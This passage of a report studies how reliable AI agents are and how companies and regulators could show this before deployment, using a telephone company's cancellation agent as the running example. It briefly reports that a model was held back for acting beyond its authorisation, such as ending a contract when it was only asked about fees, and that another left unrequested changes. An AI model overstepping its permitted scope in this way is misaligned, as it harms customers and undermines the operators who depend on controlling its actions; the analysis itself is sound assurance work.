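where h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is exactly 16 hours and the 80 per cent horizon exactly 3, b is about 0.83. The same curve then gives a horizon of 68 minutes at 90 per cent, 27 minutes at 95 per cent and less than 4 minutes at 99 per cent.

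The last figures are extrapolated and could be badly wrong, because near 99 per cent a few faulty tasks or an error in the assumed curve would change them completely. Still, they show why a model that succeeds at two-day tasks half the time might be unfit to do ten-minute tasks unsupervised.

### More capable models that developers held back

Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. An agent with this fault, if asked to look up the fee for leaving a contract, might also end the contract. It could have a high success rate on its assigned tasks and still be unacceptable.

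One shelved model is not evidence of a trend. It may have been worse than its predecessors, or OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard after the incidents of that summer. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running the same tests on the earlier models.

Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, reports that on its own tasks and with the same visible settings, GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5, both in single attempts and over repeated runs. GPT-5.6 also left behind more unrequested changes. Toloka tested the models at different times and could not rule out hidden changes by the provider. Because GPT-5.6 had a lower success rate, the result shows that a newer model can be worse at a company's tasks, but it doesn't show that a more successful model is less reliable.

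### The optimists' case

Optimists can point to the standard definition of reliability, the probability of operating without failure. By that definition, GPT-5.5 is more reliable than GPT-5.2 at the airline tasks, because it fails on 20.5 per cent of attempts instead of 39.7. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be as independent of accuracy as possible, so it is unsurprising that gains in accuracy produce only modest gains on those measures.

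Rabanser's team replies that the standard definition does not yet work for agents because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will receive, or under what conditions it should work. They offer their scores as a practical substitute until someone does. This is reasonable for a general-purpose agent, but a telephone company that knows what its customers ask can come much closer to the standard definition. What matters most to that company is a lower failure rate.

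Measurements other than accuracy also give the optimistic view some support. The best models break fewer rules than early ones, and their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. The four agents with the highest average accuracy also have the highest average outcome consistency, between 0.81 and 0.87. If consistency dips and then recovers as models improve, the flat trend so far is a poor predictor of the next few years.

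A stricter standard may also add less delay than it seems to. Raising the 80 per cent horizon from 3 hours to 16 takes about 2.4 doublings. If that horizon doubled every four months, models could complete 16-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time in about ten months. By the same reasoning, 99 per cent success is about eight doublings away, or nearly three years, provided that the shape of the curve stays the same.

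CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Princeton HAL declared it solved after running Claude Opus 4.5 with different surrounding software and correcting grading errors. This suggests that some failures blamed on models come from the surrounding software or the test. Rabanser's design is also limited, since a different set-up might have changed the reliability scores.

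A solved benchmark does not show that the remaining failures are harmless, and a high average can include both tasks a model always fails and tasks it fails only sometimes. Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, lists the results of five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task. Of 20 alphabetically consecutive tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 12 on every attempt, six on some attempts and two on none. Its success rate on the 20 tasks was 77 per cent, but a user who needed all five attempts to succeed could rely on it for only 60 per cent of them.

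### A result that would decide the question

The disagreement is partly about whether reliability improves only because accuracy does. Researchers could test this by comparing an older and a newer model at equal accuracy. They would give the newer model harder tasks of the same kind, so that each model succeeded 80 per cent of the time, and use the same number of runs and sampling settings for both. If the newer model was more consistent, better at identifying its own failures and less harmful when it failed, its reliability would have improved independently of accuracy. If the two models were alike in these respects, higher accuracy would fully explain the improvement in reliability.

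That experiment would not show whether waiting for a better model is enough for the telephone company. To find out, researchers would have to keep the tasks the same across several generations of models and count serious silent failures, such as ending the wrong contract, separately. Suppose all failures fell from 20 conversations in 100 to 2. If serious ones fell at least as fast, from 5 to 0.5 or lower, the optimists would be right about these tasks. If they fell only to 2, every remaining failure would be serious, and customers might have stopped checking for mistakes after years of better service.

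## What can be shown before an agent is deployed

A telephone company needs some assurance before it launches an agent. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. The company can get part of that confidence by reading the program if the agent is scripted, but if the agent is a language model, it has to rely mainly on samples of the agent's behaviour, which support only limited claims.

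### What reading a script can show

A lawyer who spends two minutes on each reply in a 400-reply script can read them all in about 13 hours and correct any that misstate the cancellation terms. If the menu is short enough, developers can also test every path. The company then knows which sentences customers can receive and which steps must come before a cancellation, as long as the engine runs the script as written.

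The lawyer cannot tell how customers will react to the replies, a problem Tessa's developers also had. Whatever the design, the company has to observe conversations to learn whether an agent understands its customers and serves them well. With a scripted agent, however, the company can first rule out certain failures by reading the script.

Reading a language-model agent's system prompt rules out much less, because the model may not follow it.

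### Why nobody can test every message

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of 20 words. Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, testing the remaining 10³⁰ at a million per second would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ years. Testing whole conversations would take even longer, since most contain more than one message.

A company can estimate how often an agent's conversations fail from a sample of them, much as a polling firm can estimate a vote without asking every voter. *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (National Law Review, 2026), an article about mental-health apps, argues that truly assuring the safety or reliability of an AI product is impossible because its possible outputs may be infinite. That is right if assurance means checking every output.

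### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of conversations, and the company tests n conversations, chosen independently from the operational profile. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the company sees no failures, it can ask how high p could be before such a clean record became improbable. The usual limit is a probability of 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

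Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n conversations without a failure, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, because an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a record. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean conversations. If some of them fail, it needs more:

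| Failures observed | 95% upper limit | Conversations needed to claim less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

The company has to choose n before it starts testing. If it continues until the record looks good enough, the 95 per cent figure no longer holds exactly.

Even a good agent can easily fail this test. An agent that fails in 1 conversation in 20,000 fails half as often as the claim allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 conversations without a failure. An agent that fails in 1 in 100,000 would pass about three times in four.

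Someone also has to decide whether each conversation went well. At five minutes each, reading 30,000 transcripts takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A model can do the first reading, but its mistakes weaken the claim. If it detects only 80 per cent of failures, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, and the company needs 37,500 conversations instead of 30,000.

Most current agents fail far more often than 1 time in 10,000, so the company may simply want to measure the rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for this. To estimate a failure rate of about p to within a margin d, the number of tests must be at least

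n = (z/d)² × p

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If the agent fails in about 2 per cent of conversations and the company wants to know the rate to within half a percentage point, it needs about 3,100 conversations. That is a realistic amount of work for a large company.

### When 30,000 tests are worth only 300

The rule of three assumes that each test provides fresh evidence. A company might instead write 300 customer scenarios and run each one 100 times. If the agent either always succeeds or always fails on a given scenario, the repeats add nothing, and the limit is 3/300, or 1 per cent. In between, a standard correction divides the number of tests by

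1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 100 runs and a correlation of 0.2, the 30,000 tests are worth about 1,440, so the company can claim only a failure rate below about 1 in 480.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, where they tested a program that reads official hazard statements for chemicals. They ran each of three models ten times on each of nine substances, and GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in its 90 runs. The upper end of their estimate of its failure rate was 3.6 per cent when they treated every run as a separate test, but 33.5 per cent when they counted each substance once.

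The tests must also resemble real use. If a tenth of customers want to end a contract, 30,000 clean conversations include about 3,000 from them, so the limit on the failure rate for those customers is 1 in 1,000. A company that cares most about wrong cancellations should test more of these conversations than the operational profile contains, and report that result separately.

Before launch, the company may not know the operational profile well. Tunctürk and colleagues describe a way to show this uncertainty. If m of M logged conversations concern a certain request, its share of future conversations lies between

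m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s)

where s sets how cautious the estimate is. If s is 2 and none of 50 logged customers asked to transfer a contract to a relative, the share could be anything from 0 to 3.8 per cent. With 1,000 logged customers, the upper figure falls to 0.2 per cent.

The profile also drifts as prices, products and customers change. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the rule of three to telephone-support conversations to estimate how often an agent will reach a new situation. After 150 conversations with nothing new, the estimate is that fewer than 2 per cent of future conversations will contain one. But the count has to start again when the mix of tasks changes.

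### What happens to the evidence after an update

Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever the company edits the prompt or the provider updates the model. If the company can test 30,000 conversations a month and the provider updates the model every month, the evidence is out of date as soon as it is complete. Some of the old evidence probably still applies after a small edit, but the company needs a reason to think so, which is hard to give when the prompt feeds into every reply.

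Fixing a failure is also an update. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. They thought confidence in a repair could come only from running the program for a long time afterwards without a failure.

They also showed that finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns. In data from a military-style command and control system, the average time between failures was 289 units after testers had dealt with 40 failures, and 1,054 units after they had dealt with 130. But the total testing time grew much faster, from 22 times that average to about 70 times. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first. The rest take longer to appear, and removing them improves reliability less.

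A good record with earlier updates provides only modest reassurance. If n updates have all gone well and the company has no other information, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance that the next one will go well at

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten good updates, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that the next one will also be good at 11/12, or about 92 per cent. This estimate assumes that the next update resembles the previous ten, which is doubtful when a provider replaces the underlying model.

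### Older warnings about critical software

Engineers who worked on aircraft and nuclear plants faced a harder version of the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

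Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the program, the chance that it will run for a further time t after running perfectly for a time T is

T/(T + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again. For an agent with 30,000 clean test conversations, the formula gives a 75 per cent chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean. A company that handles 10,000 conversations a day would have a one-in-four chance of at least one failure on the first day.

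This would change little without strong reasons to trust the program beforehand, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone had such reasons for complex software. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise concluded that the levels of reliability one can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) was somewhat more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

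The telephone company's claim is modest enough to test by Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, since simulated customers could hold 30,000 conversations in parallel in a day or two. Their warning applies more directly to an agent whose rare failures could kill someone. To show that a health chatbot gives fatal advice in fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations, its developers would need 30 million conversations without fatal advice, and someone competent would have to judge them.

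### Why a second model may not help much

If three models each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together about 3 times in 10,000. A company might therefore let three models vote on each action instead of testing a single model more thoroughly.

Butler and Finelli objected that programs written separately from the same specification do not fail independently. They cited an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who gave 27 versions of a program a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

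Tunctürk and colleagues also tested a majority vote among their three models. On substances with several hazard statements, the worst model failed in 30 of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69, the best in none of 70, and the vote in 1 of 70. The vote protected against the two weaker models' failures, but the researchers had no evidence that it was better than using the best model alone. The sample was very small, and all the middle model's failures came from one substance.

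The program that counts the votes can fail as well. If it fails with probability v, and at least two models fail with probability q, the whole system fails with probability

v + (1 − v) × q

so adding models can never bring the failure rate below v. In the chemical example, a counting program that failed 5 per cent of the time would have largely cancelled the vote's advantage over the middle model.

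### One cancellation in a hybrid agent

A company can also limit the effects of a model's mistakes. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argued that engineers can analyse a life-critical system accurately only if few parts interact and the ways they fail together are simple. Developers can apply this principle to a hybrid agent by keeping the consequential decisions in a small amount of ordinary code.

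Several companies sell or publish tools for building such agents. In Rasa's CALM, a language model turns each message into commands, such as starting a procedure or filling a slot, and procedures written by developers determine what happens next. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails lets developers add checks on a model's inputs and outputs. Salesforce's Agent Script lets developers combine fixed logic with steps left to the model.

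In a design close to the first of these, a cancellation could begin with a logged-in customer writing in October, "My son's moved out, so we can stop his phone. End of next month is fine."

1. The language model produces three commands: start the procedure for ending a contract, set the phone number to the son's, and set the date to 30 November. The software ignores any output that is not on its list of commands.
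2. Ordinary code checks that the number belongs to the customer's account and that the contract can end on that date.
3. The procedure finds an empty slot and asks where to send the last bill. The model extracts the address from her reply.
4. The code looks up the contract and calculates a leaving fee of $60.
5. The code displays a prewritten message with the number, date, fee and address, above a "Confirm" button. Only pressing the button counts as consent, so the model does not have to interpret "yeah, I suppose".
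6. The code ends the contract, stores a record of the confirmation and sends a prewritten receipt.

Some failures are now impossible unless the code or its data are wrong, while others remain:

| Possible failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| The model tries to end the contract without consent | The code refuses |
| The model invents a fee of $20 | The confirmation shows $60, and the customer pays $60 if she goes ahead |
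| The model picks her daughter's number | The wrong number appears in the confirmation, but she may not notice |
| She wanted to pause the contract | She may confirm a cancellation by mistake |
| The model does not recognise that she wants to leave | She goes on paying for the phone |
| She asks a side question about refunds and the model answers it freely | Nothing prevents a false answer |

The last failure resembles the false advice in the Air Canada case. The company could have the agent answer questions about refunds only with approved text. Like a scripted system, the agent would then be protected against inventing policies but would handle unforeseen questions poorly. The customer who wants to keep her mother's voicemail greeting would still need a member of staff, because no procedure covers her request.

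### How far the written rules can be trusted

The code that permits a cancellation can be very small. It might check only five yes-or-no conditions: the customer has logged in, the number is hers, the date is allowed, the fee was on the screen, and she pressed the button. Only one of the 32 possible combinations should permit the cancellation. A developer can test them all in seconds, and the result stays valid when the provider updates the language model.

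Littlewood and Strigini thought mathematical proof might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems like this, but in 1993 they knew of no such problem for which it had. They also pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. The code might correctly check that the number is on the customer's account even though the billing system has put someone else's number there.

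Limiting the model in this way also makes the risk easier to calculate. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how a suitable architecture can reduce an assessor's calculation to simple arithmetic. A version for the telephone company could use two figures. One is the share of conversations in which the model attempts a cancellation without consent, which testers can measure. The other is the probability that the code contains any fault that would let such a cancellation through. If the first is 1 in 200 and the second is 1 in 100, the risk per conversation is at most

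1/200 × 1/100 = 1/20,000

The company would need 60,000 clean conversations to support the same claim by testing the whole agent. But the second figure is a judgement by people who have examined the code. The multiplication is also valid only if the model is no more likely to make this mistake when the code is faulty. The calculation covers only mistakes that the code can recognise, and does not measure how often customers confirm the wrong number.

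Measurements of such designs mostly cover what a program can check. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested models that translate ordinary English into a formal language for engineering designs. On the first attempt, 309 of 604 outputs followed the language's rules. When a program checked each output and the model tried again after an error, all 604 outputs eventually followed the rules. The researchers calculated that the failure rate for similar cases was below about 0.5 per cent, which matches the rule of three. An output can follow every rule and still misrepresent the English text, just as the telephone company's model can produce a valid command for the wrong phone.

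Companies that sell hybrid agents make broader claims. *How LLM Agents Work in Conversational AI* (Ortiz, 2025), an article on Rasa's website, recommends safety layers that direct an agent to trusted sources or pass sensitive cases to a person, but it gives no failure rates with and without these layers. A buyer would need that comparison, including how often the layers block ordinary customer requests.

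### Safety cases

The company now has evidence from a review of the code, tests of the model, and the record of earlier versions. A safety case is a written argument that connects such evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's Ministry of Defence has required its contractors to provide similar documents for software, instead of only showing that they followed recommended practices.

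For wrong cancellations, the telephone company's case might contain these claims:

- The agent can end a contract only after the customer presses "Confirm". The evidence is the review of the code and the test of all 32 combinations.
- The confirmation shows the wrong contract in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cancellations. The evidence is 3,000 clean test cancellations, sampled from past messages.
- Most customers notice when it does. The evidence is a trial in which researchers deliberately put the wrong number in the message.
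- The company can reverse a wrong cancellation within a day. The evidence is a rehearsal with the billing department.

Writing the case out this way makes its weak points easier to find. The third claim is probably the weakest, since people often press "Confirm" without reading. If only half of them notice the mistake, the risk of a wrong cancellation is 1 in 2,000, and the company can decide whether that is acceptable.

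A safety case can also make poor evidence look rigorous. Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers often combined different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. They calculated that a good development record followed by a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. The people who write a safety case usually want the product to go ahead, so someone outside the project should try to refute it.

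### Staged release

Even in good tests, simulated customers may differ from real ones. The company can first run the agent on real requests without letting it act, while staff answer the customers and compare its proposed replies with their own. This puts no one at risk, but each customer responds to what the employee wrote, so the company does not learn what would have happened after the agent's reply.

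The next step is to give the agent a small, random share of customers. Suppose the company handles 10,000 conversations a day, its reviewers can read 100 of them, and the agent cancels the wrong contract in 1 conversation in 1,000. The reviewers will need ten days on average to find the first wrong cancellation, however many customers use the agent. By then, about 100 customers will have lost the wrong contract if everyone uses the agent, but only about one if 1 per cent of customers do.

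A slow start also delays the evidence. At 100 conversations a day, the company needs 300 days to collect 30,000. It could instead collect 3,000 in 30 days at 1 per cent, then move to 10 per cent and collect the other 27,000 in 27 days. The reviewers could read only a tenth of the conversations in the second stage, so they would need help.

Monitoring has to continue after full release, because the profile drifts and the model may change. Complaints are a poor substitute for reading a random sample of conversations, because customers can't report failures they haven't noticed. The company also needs a way to switch the agent off and a working replacement, such as the old menu.

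### Woebot and the FDA

The company behind Woebot, a mental-health chatbot, faced a regulator's requirements for such evidence. The app, launched in 2017, taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, mostly in sentences the company's staff had written in advance. About 1.5 million people had used it when the company closed it on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) requirements for authorisation. She added that the agency had not yet worked out how to regulate language models, which the company wanted to use.

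This is the company's own account, and businesses close for many reasons. But people could still talk about depression with general-purpose chatbots, whose makers do not sell them as medical devices. So a company seeking authorisation for a largely scripted product had to produce more evidence than companies whose chatbots could generate any reply.

In November 2025, an advisory committee to the FDA discussed a hypothetical device, a therapist based on a language model that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted trials with patients like those who would use the device, and analyses that counted harmful events and missed cases. It considered a waiting list a poor comparison group. Tessa's trial had used one, so it is unclear whether users benefited from the chatbot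 in particular or from getting any help at all.

The committee also advised that monitoring after release should collect the same kinds of evidence as the trials before release, and track that evidence over time. Members were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. They discussed requiring proof that a version that diagnosed and treated people without a doctor worked as well as one with human involvement.

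Trials of ordinary size cannot rule out rare harm. If 300 people use a device and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Developers can separately use many simulated conversations to test how a device responds to suicidal messages, but these tests do not show whether it would recognise when a real person hints at suicide without mentioning it.

Updates were another concern. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) describes an existing procedure for manufacturers to set out planned software changes in advance. At the public hearing, two speakers from MIT asked for access so that independent researchers could test devices continuously. Asked about monitoring, Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research charity, said that constantly changing systems are nearly impossible to evaluate, especially for an agency with few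 staff. A manufacturer could avoid part of this problem by staying on one version of the model, but it would then miss improvements to the model's safety.

At the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them a generative product for a mental-health condition. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, Moen (2026), who writes for a company that makes an app, found that the agency's list had grown to 1,614 devices by 29 September 2026 and still included no such product. The FDA did publish a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds on 18 August 2026 (FDA, 2026), so Moen's claim that nothing public had followed the meeting is too strong.

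The FDA's paper proposes a "competency assessment" modelled loosely on the training of doctors. A device would first be tested on benchmarks, and then a clinical study would confirm the results. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would adjust its requirements to a device's clinical importance and how autonomous it is. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and the comment period ended on 19 October.

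According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) claims that the US government already lets medical AI reach patients before its safety is proven, but the FDA's discussion paper only raises the possibility.

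That exchange makes sense when monitoring can detect a failure before it has harmed many people and the harm is reversible, as when a telephone company can restore a contract. Evidence from before release matters more when a failure could involve a person in a suicidal crisis, who may stop replying, and the manufacturer may never learn what happened.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some of this evidence, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness or sort emergency calls. An agent that answers questions about phone contracts would not normally be classed as high-risk, although the Act separately requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine.

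Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets out what high-risk systems must achieve:

- They must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle.
- Their instructions must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it.
- They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people. Backup plans can help to achieve this.
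- If they go on learning after release, their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs become the material for further learning.
- They must resist attempts to manipulate them, for example through altered training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

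Article 15 does not set a limit on failures or a minimum number of tests. A provider could state that its agent was accurate in 97 per cent of test conversations without showing that the tests resembled real use. Regulators will have to decide whether the provider must also report where the conversations came from, how many were independent, and which version of the model was tested.
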